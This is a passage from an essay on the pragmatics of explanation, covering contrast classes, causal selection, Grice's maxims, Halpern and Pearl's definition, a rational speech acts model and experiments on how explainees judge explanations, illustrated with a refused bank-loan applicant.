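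Their own example is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, rather than on another day that year or not that year at all. The relevance relation is astral influence, and A is a true description of the sky at his birth. This answer seems to do well on all three of van Fraassen's tests. Astronomical records make A practically certain. An astrologer who already knows the date of death can devise a theory on which A strongly favours that date. And if the sky at birth mainly determines a person's fate, no other answer can do better or make this one irrelevant.

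Lloyd and Anderson, drawing on work by Alan Richardson, reply that this misreads van Fraassen. Elsewhere in the book, van Fraassen writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context then determines which of the scientifically relevant factors count. He would therefore reject the astrological question without evaluating the answer. This seems a fair account of what he meant, and it repairs the theory. But the definition of a why-question has to include the restriction, because the triple alone doesn't.

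Kitcher and Salmon think any such repair creates a problem for van Fraassen, who holds that science aims only at theories that fit what we can observe, and that explanatory power is not a further objective virtue. They argue that he must either let anything explain anything or accept an objective virtue of the kind he rejects. Lloyd and Anderson answer that our best theories are the only means anyone has of telling which relations are objective. Kitcher and Salmon themselves appeal to twentieth-century science when they reject astral influence.

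That is a good reply about how scientists work, but Lloyd and Anderson accept that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question. This has the awkward consequence that a Renaissance court astrologer might have given a proper explanation of a king's death. Defenders of the ontic view would say he only believed he had explained it.

Another reply is to restrict R to causal dependence, as *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* does to exclude irrelevant information. In its example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who did not know that men cannot become pregnant might be less surprised after hearing about the pills. But the pills do not explain why he did not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. The same test excludes the canary and the stars, and it implies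 that the tower explains the shadow rather than the reverse.

Weaker restrictions admit facts that don't explain the topic. Salmon shows that an answer can imply the topic without explaining it. If Horace belongs to a school board whose members are all bald, it follows that he is bald, but his place on the board does not explain his baldness. An answer can also change the topic's probability without explaining it, as Janet's case showed.

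Requiring causal dependence does make answers about purposes harder to accommodate. The oxygen that reaches the tissues today did not cause today's heartbeat. A defender of the requirement has to read "to bring oxygen to the tissues" as a shortened claim about the past, perhaps that animals whose blood delivered oxygen survived and passed on their hearts. This kind of reading is plausible for hearts and for towers, and it seems worth accepting in order to exclude the canary.

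The objection does not affect contrast classes. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects the view that context selects both a relevance relation and a contrast, but it treats the two claims as separate. Someone can hold that only causes explain and still think that the contrast determines which causes to mention.

### Why Smith and not Jones?

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton proposes a difference condition for explaining why one thing happened rather than another. The explanation should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second.

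His main example is paresis, a disease of the brain that can follow untreated syphilis. Smith has paresis and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis no longer explains the contrast, even though it is still a cause of his paresis. The explainer then has to find another difference between them, and there may be no known difference.

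Kitcher traces the paresis example to Michael Scriven, who used it to argue that an explanation need not show the event was to be expected. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so Smith's syphilis did not make his paresis likely. But it can still explain why Smith has paresis and Jones, who never had syphilis, does not.

Lewis illustrated his rival proposal with his own travels. On his account, Monash University's invitation explains why he went there rather than to Oxford in 1979, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford. His wish to see friends does not explain it, because he had friends in both places. Lipton asks us to suppose that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it would not explain his choice. Lipton's condition correctly rules out the Monash invitation as an explanation in this case, because Oxford's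 invitation is its counterpart.

Suppose the bank approved three people the applicant knows, each with exactly the 40 points required. We can apply the condition to the bank's rule by comparing their figures with her income of 40 thousand, debt of 20 thousand and one year in her job.

| Compared with | Income (thousands) | Debt (thousands) | Years in job | What explains the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
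| Her neighbour | 40 | 20 | 5 | Years in the job |
| Her sister | 40 | 4 | 1 | Debt |
| Her colleague | 56 | 20 | 1 | Income |

The refusal and the rule are the same in every row. What changes is which of her three figures the clerk should mention.

Real cases usually differ in more than one way, and Lipton leaves open what to say about them. A friend who earns 50 thousand, owes 10 thousand and has been in her job for a year scores 44. If the applicant had matched only the friend's income or only the friend's debt, she would have scored 34 and been refused the loan, so the clerk should mention both. An uncle who earns 60 thousand, owes nothing and has been in his job for a year scores 64. Matching either of his figures would have brought the applicant to 44, which is enough for the loan. The difference condition identifies income and debt in both comparisons, but it doesn't distinguish the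 first case, where she needs both changes, from the second, where either is enough.

Lipton thinks a question about Jones is often really about Smith. We want to know how Smith's past would have been different if he had not developed paresis, but that is too vague to answer because there are so many ways of not developing it. When we compare him with Jones, the explainer knows to hold fixed everything the two men have in common and look at the differences. The asker does not have to know what they have in common.

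Asking why one thing happened rather than another also helps with practical problems. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a complete deduction of the smoke from laws and prior conditions. Many of the causes listed would also be causes of the car's normal running, so removing one might stop the engine altogether. An answer to why the car is smoking rather than running normally would help him more.

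Some contrasts involve only one case. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, without a second thermometer in which it fell. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* argues that Smith and Jones involve a different type of contrast from Adam's choice of what to do with the apple. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which builds a formal model on Lipton's condition, also distinguishes the two. "Why P rather than Q?" compares what happened with a hypothetical alternative, while "Why P but Q?" compares it with something that happened in another situation. A clerk can answer the first kind of question from the applicant's file and the scoring rule, but for the second he needs somebody else's file, which he may have no right to discuss.

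### Is the choice of cause arbitrary?

Mill called the way people choose a cause capricious, and in 1973 Lewis said he had nothing to say about such "principles of invidious discrimination". In *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988), Germund Hesslow replied that the choice only looks arbitrary because people leave part of the question unstated.

Hesslow argues that when we explain why an object has some property, we compare it with other objects that lack the property. Conditions that all the objects share can't account for the difference, so the explanation should cite conditions on which they differ. Whether they differ on a given condition is a matter of fact. Two people who name different causes of the same event have often chosen different comparisons. They are then explaining different things, and both may be right.

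An example Lipton takes from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré fits this argument. An Indian peasant says that a drought caused a famine, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to stock enough food. The peasant can compare this year with years when the rains came, and the official can compare India with countries that had a drought but also had reserves. Neither choice is arbitrary. If they agreed on a comparison, they could settle any remaining disagreement by checking rainfall records and grain stores.

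To some extent, Hesslow has only moved the arbitrary choice from the cause to the comparison. The facts of the famine don't determine whether to compare it with other years or with other countries. But people choose comparisons for reasons, and others can ask whether a given comparison suits the purpose. If a ministry responsible for food reserves compares this year only with rainy years, it has chosen poorly or picked a comparison that helps it avoid blame.

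Hesslow's argument also requires the comparison to leave only one important difference, which the example of the friend and the uncle at the bank does not do. The argument does show that the answer can be objective even though somebody had to choose the question. Schweder reaches a similar position by placing the beliefs and presuppositions of both explainer and asker in a "reference class". Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, instead looks for a principle that doesn't depend on the asker. She proposes that the causes we highlight reflect a trade-off between abstraction and stability.

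### When nobody states a contrast

Most people who ask why something happened don't say what they are comparing it with. Hart and Honoré observed that we then tend to compare the event with the normal course of things. After a railway accident, investigators name a bent rail as the cause and leave out the train's ordinary speed and weight. The train would not have derailed in the same way without that speed and weight, but trains run with both every day without an accident.

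Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski turned this into a psychological theory, the abnormal conditions focus model, in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986). Psychologists had been studying how people use three kinds of information to explain behaviour: whether other people do the same thing, whether this person does it in other situations, and whether this person has done it in the same situation before. Hilton and Slugoski argued that each kind provides a comparison. If John laughs at a comedian and almost nobody else does, John is unusual. If John laughs at no other comedian, the comedian is unusual. If John has never laughed at this comedian before, something about the occasion must be unusual.

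In their experiments, participants read brief descriptions of events together with such information, and judged what had caused the events. Their judgments largely followed the comparisons that made one factor stand out. Some of the events were routine, such as a woman buying something at the supermarket. Participants already knew that most shoppers buy something, so hearing that other people did so too helped them much less in finding a cause than hearing that other people hardly ever did. They were evidently comparing the event with what they knew to be normal, as well as with the cases the experimenters described.

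In these experiments, the information that made a factor unusual was also evidence about what had caused the event. Later researchers separated the two by telling participants exactly how the causes worked and varying only what was normal. *Causal selection and causal decision theory* (McHugh, 2024) reproduces two versions of one of their stories, about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. In one, only administrative assistants may take the pens, and the receptionist has repeatedly e-mailed people to remind them. In the other, professors may take them too. In both, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen on Monday morning, and later the receptionist has no pen when she needs to take an important message.

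In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward reports on experiments in which a professor and an assistant take the same number of pens, and the receptionist would have had one left if either had taken none. When only assistants are allowed to take pens, people rate the professor's action as more of a cause than the assistant's, because he broke a rule. "Normal" in these experiments therefore covers what is permitted as well as what is common.

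Whether people favour the abnormal or the normal factor as the cause depends on whether the outcome needed both. In experiments that Woodward also describes, Icard and colleagues (2017) asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each of two factors caused an outcome. Participants rated the abnormal factor higher when the outcome needed both factors, but the normal one higher when either was enough and both were present. Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) asked people to choose between two "because" sentences and found largely the same pattern.

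Both results make sense if people imagine each factor with the other in its usual state. Suppose a fire needs both lightning and dry leaves, and there are dry leaves on nine days out of ten but lightning on only one. Lightning is then close to *sufficient* in normal conditions, because it will start a fire nine times out of ten, while dry leaves will be followed by a fire only one time in ten.

Suppose either of two pumps can flood a cellar. One runs on most days and the other rarely does, but today both are running. Without the usual pump, the cellar would normally have stayed dry, because the other would have been off. Without the rare one, the usual pump would normally have flooded it anyway, so the usual pump is closer to being *necessary*. Icard and colleagues propose that people favour causes that combine necessity and sufficiency in this way. Quillien and Lucas (2023) develop the related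 idea that people judge a cause by imagining how things might have gone otherwise, and they add a formal model of which alternatives come to mind.

Woodward thinks that combining necessity and sufficiency fits much of the evidence but not all. In at least one case he prefers the idea that people pick out the factor it would be best to change to produce or prevent the outcome. On either account, selection follows regular patterns and gives people information they can use, which counts against Mill and supports Hesslow. But both accounts also imply that comparison with the normal case is more complicated than looking for whatever is unusual.

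There is also evidence that what is normal affects which cause people pick out, but not every judgment they make about causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Everyone says that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, and Woodward expects them to say this however often either child throws rocks. He cites experiments with simulated collisions in which frequency made no difference in cases of this kind. This fits the two-stage compromise between the ontic and pragmatic views, although the stages are not completely separate. In experiments by Cheng and Novick (1991), people did not call a factor a cause at all if it was always present, as oxygen is almost everywhere on Earth.

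Leaving the contrast unstated is risky when the explainer and the explainee have different ideas of what is normal. Suppose most of the refused applicant's friends have also been in their jobs for about a year, but owe very little. She sees her debt as the obvious explanation for the refusal. The bank's typical borrower owes as much as she does but has been in the same job for ten years, so the clerk thinks first of her single year. Both compare her with an ordinary person, as does a program that uses an average applicant as its baseline. If the letter gives only her "time in employment" as the reason, she may reasonably wonder why the bank singled out something that is true of most of her friends.

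## How do the explainee's knowledge and purpose narrow the choice?

An applicant who reads that the bank refused her a loan because of her "time in employment" may conclude that her debt was not a problem. Nothing in the letter states this, and it is false, because paying off 16 thousand of it would have got her the loan. But the conclusion is reasonable if she assumes the bank was trying to help, since a helpful bank would have mentioned the debt.

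In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation in general depends on an assumption like hers. People expect one another to cooperate, and Grice spelled out what that involves in four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

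Because hearers expect speakers to follow these maxims, they can infer much that the speaker doesn't say. The maxims apply to explanation with little change, but they don't settle the hard part, which is how much information a conversation needs and what is relevant to it. Both depend on what the explainee already knows and what she wants to do.

### Making a fact less surprising

Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1980 that people want explanations for facts that surprise them, meaning facts they had considered fairly improbable. On his account, an explanation supplies information that would have made the fact more probable to the explainee if they had known it beforehand. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* adapts one of his examples, in which Alice comes back from a work trip, Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome.

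Suppose Alice gets a tan if she is in Rome and it is sunny there, or if she visits a tanning salon. Before seeing her, Bob put the chance of her being in Rome at 0.3, of sun in Rome at 0.5 and of a salon visit at 0.1, all independent. The chance of a tan was then 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.235. If he had known she was in Rome, it would have been 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so her answer that she was in Rome makes the tan less surprising.

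It would not have done so if Bob had already known about the trip, because the chance would already have been 0.55. It also would not have done so if he had known that it had rained in Rome all week, because then only the salon could have tanned her, and the chance would have been 0.1 with or without the trip.

However, Gärdenfors's test is too permissive. If the explainee does not know that men cannot become pregnant, the man's birth control pills pass the test as an explanation of why he is not pregnant. The usual remedy is to require that the explanans helped to cause the fact being explained.

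The simplest test for a cause is whether the fact would have occurred without it, but this test misses causes when either of two would have been enough. If Alice went to sunny Rome and also visited a tanning salon, either alone would have given her a tan, so by this test neither caused it. Philosophers therefore also apply the test to a slightly altered case. If Alice had not gone to Rome, she would have needed the salon to get a tan, so the salon counts as an *actual cause* of it, and the trip counts as one by the same reasoning.

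### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl combined the two ideas in 2005. Their definition refers to the situations that the explainee considers possible, given what she knows. As Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, set it out, a statement explains a fact to someone if it meets four conditions:

- She is certain of the fact.
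- In every situation she considers possible where the statement is true, it describes an actual cause of the fact.
- No part of the statement would meet that causal condition by itself.
- She is not already certain that the statement is true.

Once Bob has seen the tan, he considers five situations possible. With the chances given above, his beliefs are as follows (rounded).

| Rome | Sun in Rome | Salon | Belief on seeing the tan | Belief after "because I was in Rome" |
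|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.06 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0 |

Strictly, "Alice was in Rome" does not explain the tan to Bob on this definition, because in the third row she was in Rome but it rained, so the trip did not cause her tan. Halpern and Pearl soften this by measuring a statement's goodness as the probability that it explains the fact, given that it is true. For "Alice was in Rome", that probability is 0.91.

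The salon visit scores a perfect 1 because it was a cause in every row where it happened. Yet Bob thinks it less likely than the trip (0.43 against 0.70), and it would still score 1 if hardly anyone used a salon. Harding and colleagues object that an explanation can have very high goodness on this measure and a very low probability. Their objection seems right if the measure is used to choose between explanations, because the measure captures only whether a statement would explain the fact if it were true.

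They also give a counterexample to the fourth condition. A house burns down during a drought. Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that it had not rained for a while, but he knows too little about fires to tell whether either fact matters. If he asks why the house burned down, "Because it had a thatched roof" is a good answer, although he already knew about the roof.

A defender of the definition could reply that the real explanans is the causal information Bob picks up, which is new to him. Harding and colleagues think the other conditions would then add little. The third condition, for example, looks like a rule about saving effort, and it would be better to derive it from the time and effort that talking takes than to write it into a definition of explanation.

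### The conversation step by step

Their own model does this. It belongs to the rational speech acts framework, which expresses Grice's ideas mathematically by modelling people who reason about each other's choices. In the formulas below, s is a possible situation, including its causal structure, m is an answer, and a is something the explainee might do. R(a, s) is his reward for doing a in situation s.

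The model begins with a literal explainee, who takes the answer at its word. He discards every situation in which the answer is false, and keeps the others in their old proportions:

P₀(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) if m is true in s, and 0 otherwise

(∝ means the numbers are rescaled to add up to 1.) "This happened because of that" is true in s if "that" is an actual cause of "this" in s. When Alice says "because I was in Rome", only the top two rows of the table remain. Bob's belief that it was sunny in Rome rises from 0.79 to 1, and his belief that she visited the salon falls from 0.43 to 0.10.

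The word "because" lets Bob rule out the third row. If Alice had mentioned her trip without offering it as the reason, he would have had to keep that row too, and would have ended up with 0.91 for the sun and 0.18 for the salon.

The literal explainee then decides what to do:

π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(β × Σₛ P₀(s | m) × R(a, s))

The sum is the reward he expects from an action, given his new beliefs. The number β describes how reliably he chooses the action with the highest expected reward. When β is 0, he chooses at random, and as β grows, he comes closer to always choosing that action.

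The explainer knows which situation is the real one and can predict how the literal explainee will react to each answer. For her, the value of an answer is the reward he can expect to end up with:

U(m, s) = Σₐ π₀(a | m) × R(a, s)

She chooses among the answers by weighing this value against the effort of producing and understanding each one, with β′ describing how reliably she picks the best:

Choice(m | s) ∝ exp(β′ × [U(m, s) − Cost(m)])

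Finally, a more sophisticated explainee asks why she chose this answer and not another. He gives more weight to the situations in which a helpful explainer would have said what she said:

P₁(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) × Choice(m | s)

The refused applicant reasoned like this when she concluded that her debt did not matter. The sophisticated explainee then acts on his new beliefs by the same rule as the literal one, which gives his policy π₁. The goodness of an answer is the reward he gets with it minus the reward he would have got by acting on his old beliefs:

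Goodness(m, s) = Σₐ π₁(a | m) × R(a, s) − Σₐ π(a) × R(a, s)

As the formulas stand, a false answer that led the explainee to the right action would be worth as much to the explainer as a true one. In the worked examples, she avoids falsehoods because they would lead him to worse choices. Falsehoods usually have that effect, but it is not guaranteed.

### The roof or the drought

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* returns to the burnt house to show how a decision makes one cause more worth citing than another. Bob lives nearby and is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone causes such fires, drought alone causes them, both are needed, or either is enough. In fact, both are needed. Replacing the roof is worth 0 to him, while keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in such fires and −1 if it does.

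Alice can truthfully cite either the thatch or the drought. Each answer rules out exactly one of Bob's four possibilities, so in that sense they are equally informative, but they differ in usefulness. Citing the thatch rules out the only possibility in which his roof is safe, which lowers the expected value of keeping it from −1/2 to −1. Citing the drought rules out one of the three in which his roof is dangerous, which raises the expected value to −1/3.

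With β set to 1, a literal Bob replaces his roof with probability 0.73 after hearing about the thatch, 0.58 after hearing about the drought, and 0.62 if Alice says nothing. Hearing about the drought makes him slightly more likely to choose badly than hearing nothing, even though what Alice says about the cause of the fire is true.

These differences arise only if Bob sometimes makes mistakes. If he always took the option that looked better, he would replace the roof in all three cases, because he initially thought there was a 75% chance that thatch was a cause.

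The drought is a worse answer if Bob thinks about why Alice gave it. Suppose he is confident that she always gives the more useful of the two answers. He would expect her to cite the drought only if thatch played no part. If she cites it when thatch did play a part, he concludes that his roof is safe, and the probability that he replaces it drops to 0.27. The formula for goodness gives the thatch a score of about +0.11 and the drought about −0.35.

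The ranking reverses if Bob is instead deciding whether to move somewhere with more rain, and the rewards have the same pattern. Alice should then cite the drought. If she thinks Bob is equally likely to face either decision, the two answers are equally useful. But if Bob then learns elsewhere that drought causes fires, the thatch becomes the better answer, since repeating what he knows about drought would not improve either decision. The model therefore produces a preference for new information without a separate rule.

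Alice is doing more than recommending an action. Even if Bob secretly wanted his house to burn down so that he could claim on the insurance, he would still need to hear about the thatch, though he would use the information to decide to leave it in place.

Sometimes it helps to cite a cause that the explainee already knows. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is part of the reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and doesn't want to bring it up unless he has to. When Alice tells him that Charlie is cross "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday played no part, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. He therefore only needs to apologise for being late.

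The same idea applies to the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a road death, which a physician might attribute to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen took this as evidence that different settings call for different relevance relations. On the communication-first account, all four cite parts of one network of causes, and their answers differ because their listeners have different decisions to make. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the injuries would not help. The communication-first account seems a better reading of the example, because the useful answer depends on what the court needs to know and not on what physicians usually talk about.

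### When nobody knows what the answer is for

Most people who ask "why?" don't mention a decision. For these cases, Harding and colleagues imagine the explainee playing a *manipulation game*. He picks one factor to change, and his score is the probability that changing it would change the outcome, averaged over the ways things might have gone.

Suppose two billiard balls roll towards a third, and each has to get past a blocker first. One gets through 20% of the time and the other 80%. If both have to hit the third ball to send it through a gate, changing whether the unlikely ball gets through affects the outcome whenever the likely ball gets through, which is 80% of the time. Changing whether the likely ball gets through affects the outcome only 20% of the time. If a hit from either ball is enough, the figures swap. A helpful explainer should therefore cite the unusual event when the outcome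 needed both, and the usual one when either was enough. Experiments on causal selection have found this pattern.

The game also accounts for why people value causal relationships that persist when conditions change, since people can use these most often to change the outcome. The roof example covers the explainee's interests and background knowledge. Simplicity and the right level of abstraction remain from the five qualities that Harding and colleagues set out to derive.

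Explainers keep answers simple because saying more takes effort. Suppose Bob finds his milk nearly gone and asks Alice which of his two other flatmates, Charlie and Dana, took it. Both did, and Bob gets 1 point for confronting both of them and none for confronting only one. He starts out thinking each combination of culprits is equally likely. If Alice names only Charlie, Bob can't tell whether to confront Charlie alone or both flatmates, and on average he gets half a point. If she names both, he gets the full point. Adding Dana's name is worth half a point, so Alice should leave it out only if the effort of saying it outweighs that. Her name is worth less if everyone knows that Dana usually takes the milk and Charlie rarely does, because Bob will assume that Dana took some anyway.

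The right level of abstraction depends on how the explainee reasons about what else the explainer might have said. Someone who hears that a trained pigeon pecked "because the target is scarlet" will suppose that a crimson target would not have worked, since otherwise the explainer would have said "red".

The results of these derivations depend heavily on the rewards. In the pigeon example, Bob gets a point only if he buys targets in exactly the set of colours that the pigeon pecks at. The examples show that familiar qualities of good explanations can result from an attempt to be useful, but not that people value the qualities for that reason. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* accepts that an explainee with odd beliefs or interests may be best served by an explanation that lacks some of these qualities.

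The worked examples also assume an ideal explainer, who knows the whole situation and wants only to help. Explainers with aims of their own would need a different reward. The model also requires the explainee to know already which factors might be involved, and to be uncertain only about how they are connected and what values they take. This simplification matters more for the refused applicant, who may never have thought that her years in the job counted. An explanation is often most useful when it introduces a factor the explainee hadn't thought of, and the model cannot yet represent this.

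### What people infer from the choice of a cause

The model implies that explainees can learn more from an answer than the explainer states. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, tested whether people do this. In their example, your flatmate Suzy needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You remember that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which is which. When she says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", anatomy was probably her weak subject.

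In their first experiment, 154 people (after exclusions) learned about either the billiard balls or an office with a motion detector. In the office, a manager had told one of two employees to stay away, but both came in and set off the detector. For some participants the outcome required both events, while for the rest either one was enough.

Participants first chose which of the two events better explained the outcome. When the outcome needed both events, 89% chose the abnormal one (the unlikely ball or the employee who should have stayed away), compared with 32% when either event was enough.

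They then read that someone called Ben had seen a similar scene and had cited one of the two events. They rated whether he had cited the normal event or the abnormal one, from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal), with 50 meaning "unsure". The average was 85 when the outcome needed both events and 41 when either was enough, so people drew a firm conclusion only in the first case. Their own choices were similarly less consistent when either event was enough.

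The second experiment reversed the task. Its 143 participants knew which event was abnormal and had to infer from Ben's answer whether the outcome had needed both events. On a scale where 100 meant that both were definitely needed, they averaged 74 when Ben cited the abnormal event and 27 when he cited the normal one.

We can compare these averages with what people should have concluded if they expected Ben to choose as they did. When the outcome needed both events, 87% of participants chose the abnormal one, and when either was enough, 33% did. If the two arrangements were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725 that the outcome needed both, given that Ben cited the abnormal event, which is close to the observed average of 74.

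For the normal event, the rule predicts 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16, not the 0.275 that Kirfel and colleagues mistakenly give. Their figure would also be very close to participants' answers, but judged by the correct one, participants leaned in the right direction and learned less from hearing a normal cause than they could have.

People also seem to have interpreted Ben's answer by considering what they would have said themselves. Eighty participants had followed the typical pattern in their own explanations, citing the abnormal event when the outcome needed both events and the normal one when either was enough. Their judgments differed by 59 points depending on which event Ben cited. Another 44 participants had cited the abnormal event in both cases, and their judgments differed by only 31 points.

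Kirfel and colleagues point out that these inferences don't explain why people prefer the causes they do. If everyone had the opposite preferences, explainees could learn just as much. The manipulation game offers a possible reason for people's actual preferences, since it favours the cause that would be better to change.

The experiments were also unusually favourable to the explainee. Participants knew that Ben had only two sentences to choose from, and they had just made the same choice themselves. The refused applicant has no such knowledge. If the bank's letters always give exactly one reason, she can infer very little from the omission of her debt, but she can't see the rule that makes her inference fail.

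### Nine reasons to ask about the same layoffs

An explainee can get more out of an explanation by guessing what the explainer might have said. She can also check whether the explanation contains the sort of cause that her purpose requires. Leake (1991) worked out how to do this check in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*.

Leake describes a company with high taxes, foreign competition and old equipment, whose labour costs are low because it has no union. The share price falls, the managers promise not to lay anyone off, and a week later there are rumours that they will lay off a fifth of the workforce. He lists nine purposes people might have in asking why, including these five.

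| Who asks | What the explanation is for | An explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A worker who has lost her job | Seeing the next layoffs coming | The falling share price forced the company to cut costs |
| A worker still employed | Preventing future layoffs | Without a union, the contract gave no security |
| A local politician | Getting the workers rehired | High taxes made the factory unprofitable |
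| A worker deciding whether to wait | Predicting how long the layoffs will last | The cause was lasting foreign competition, not a temporary surplus of stock |
| The owner of another factory | Learning to manage better | The managers had reasons to prefer layoffs to more advertising |

All of these could be true at once, but each would serve only its own purpose. Even preventing a problem and repairing it require knowing different causes. Forming a union might protect the remaining workers, but it probably would not persuade the company to take the others back.

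Leake reduces the purposes to combinations of a few tests of a cause. Someone who wants to predict an event needs a cause that makes the event likely, that she will know about in time, and that is out of the ordinary. In *Task-Based Criteria for Judging Explanations*, a gambler learns that a team lost because it wasn't concentrating. This explanation is no use to him, since he can't observe the players' concentration before he bets, but a coach who sees them in the locker room might use it. If the team never concentrates, the explanation won't help the coach either, because it doesn't distinguish this match from the ones they won.

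Someone who wants to repair something needs to know a cause that is still operating, that she can fix, and that nothing else will make recur. If a short circuit burned out a television's transformer, replacing only the transformer is pointless because the short circuit could burn out the new one.

Leake built some of these tests into a program called ACCEPTER, which processed about 20 simple news stories and evaluated about 30 explanations of surprising events in them. One story was about a recall of Audi cars, and the program considered two explanations for it. One was that a supplier with poor quality control had made the cars, and the other was that the transmissions, which Audi's inspectors did not check, had a flaw. Both could be true, but for a mechanic the program rejected the explanation about the supplier, because a mechanic can't repair something that happened in the past. It accepted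 the explanation about the transmissions because a mechanic can replace a transmission.

By these tests, "time in employment" is a poor answer for the refused applicant. It may distinguish her from the bank's typical borrower, but she can't add four years in her job by the spring. She may, however, be able to change her debt and income.

This approach also helps an explainer decide when to stop. A man who wants to avoid another burglary needs to know only that the burglar chose his house because of an open window. A thorough account of the burglar's motives might not help him at all.

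The weak point is that someone has to identify the purpose. ACCEPTER's users told the program what each explanation was for, and Leake left to future research how a surprising event leads a person to form one purpose rather than another. His tests also require knowing the explainee's circumstances, because whether a cause is fixable depends on who will fix it and how much money they have.

### Do people rate an explanation by its use?

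Leake argued that people should prefer explanations that suit their tasks. In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) ran three experiments to test whether people actually do.

In the first, 412 people read about invented organisms and objects, such as the "glenta", a microorganism that rises to the ocean's surface by day. They rated explanations of facts like this one from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Some explanations cited a mechanism (light-seeking receptors control its movement), some a function (rising helps it replenish its oxygen) and some a category (it is a glenta, and glentas rise by day). Others were circular, such as "Because some things can rise to the ocean's surface."

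Most participants also had to predict whether a new item would have the same property. Before predicting, they would learn the new item's category, its internal causes or its function, depending on their group. Everyone read the same facts, so the groups had the same knowledge but different needs.

The second experiment, with 496 people, replaced the predictions with the work of a museum assistant, who had to group the exhibits or find the causes or purposes of their features. Every question also stated the contrast class, for example why a new kind of refrigerator gets colder, rather than staying as it was, when its contents are close to spoiling. Any effect of the task would therefore have to come from something other than the contrast. The average ratings for the two most popular kinds of explanation were as follows.

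| Task concerned | Mechanism, first experiment | Function, first experiment | Mechanism, second experiment | Function, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 7.46 | 7.27 | 7.38 | 7.23 |
| Causes | 7.44 | 6.57 | 7.29 | 6.90 |
| Functions | 6.64 | 7.49 | 6.19 | 7.52 |
| No extra task | 6.76 | 7.22 | 6.95 | 7.03 |

People who needed to know about causes rated explanations that cited a mechanism higher than people who needed to know about functions did, and the reverse held for explanations that cited a function. But people with a task about categories rated mechanisms just as highly as people with a task about causes. Needing one kind of explanation seems to make the other less satisfying.

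The effects were also small, as Vasilyeva and colleagues had expected. A matching task accounted for about 2% of the relevant variation in ratings in the first experiment and about 1% in the second, compared with 77% and 66% for the kind of explanation. Circular explanations scored around 2 whatever the task. The second experiment also lost many participants, since another 317 failed a memory check.

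A task might affect ratings just by drawing attention to certain features, so the third experiment, with 246 people, separated attention from usefulness. Some participants played a guessing game in which they learned that either causes or functions were reliable clues. Others played a shopping game that made the same features stand out without making them useful for prediction.

People who had learned that causes were reliable clues rated explanations that cited a mechanism 7.97 on average, compared with 6.78 for people who had learned that functions were. Drawing attention to causes or functions made almost no difference (6.57 and 6.70). This is good evidence that usefulness matters, at least for mechanisms. Explanations that cited a function hardly benefited. They averaged 6.13 when functions were reliable clues and 5.95 when causes were, both well below the 7.17 they received from people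 who had played neither game.

Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, similarly report that, across recent research, people find explanations more satisfying when they think they are learning something useful. They add that people are imperfect judges of what is useful. The applicant could be satisfied with a letter about her time in employment and discover only in the spring that it had left out what she should do.

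## How do the explainer's aims and the medium change what is said?

A letter may mention the applicant's time in employment and omit her debt because the clerk never saw the debt, or because the template has room for only one reason. The bank may also earn interest on the 20 thousand she already owes and prefer that she not pay it off. The cooperative model assumes that the explainer knows everything and wants to help, so it doesn't cover these cases.

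The psychologist Bertram Malle allows for all of them in *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004). On his account, an explainer's choice depends on

- *information requirements*: what anyone would have to know to give a certain kind of explanation;
- *information access*: what this explainer actually knows;
- *pragmatic goals*: what the explainer hopes to achieve, such as passing on knowledge, winning the explainee's trust or making somebody look irrational;
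- *functional capacities*: what each kind of explanation can achieve, which limits the goals it can serve.

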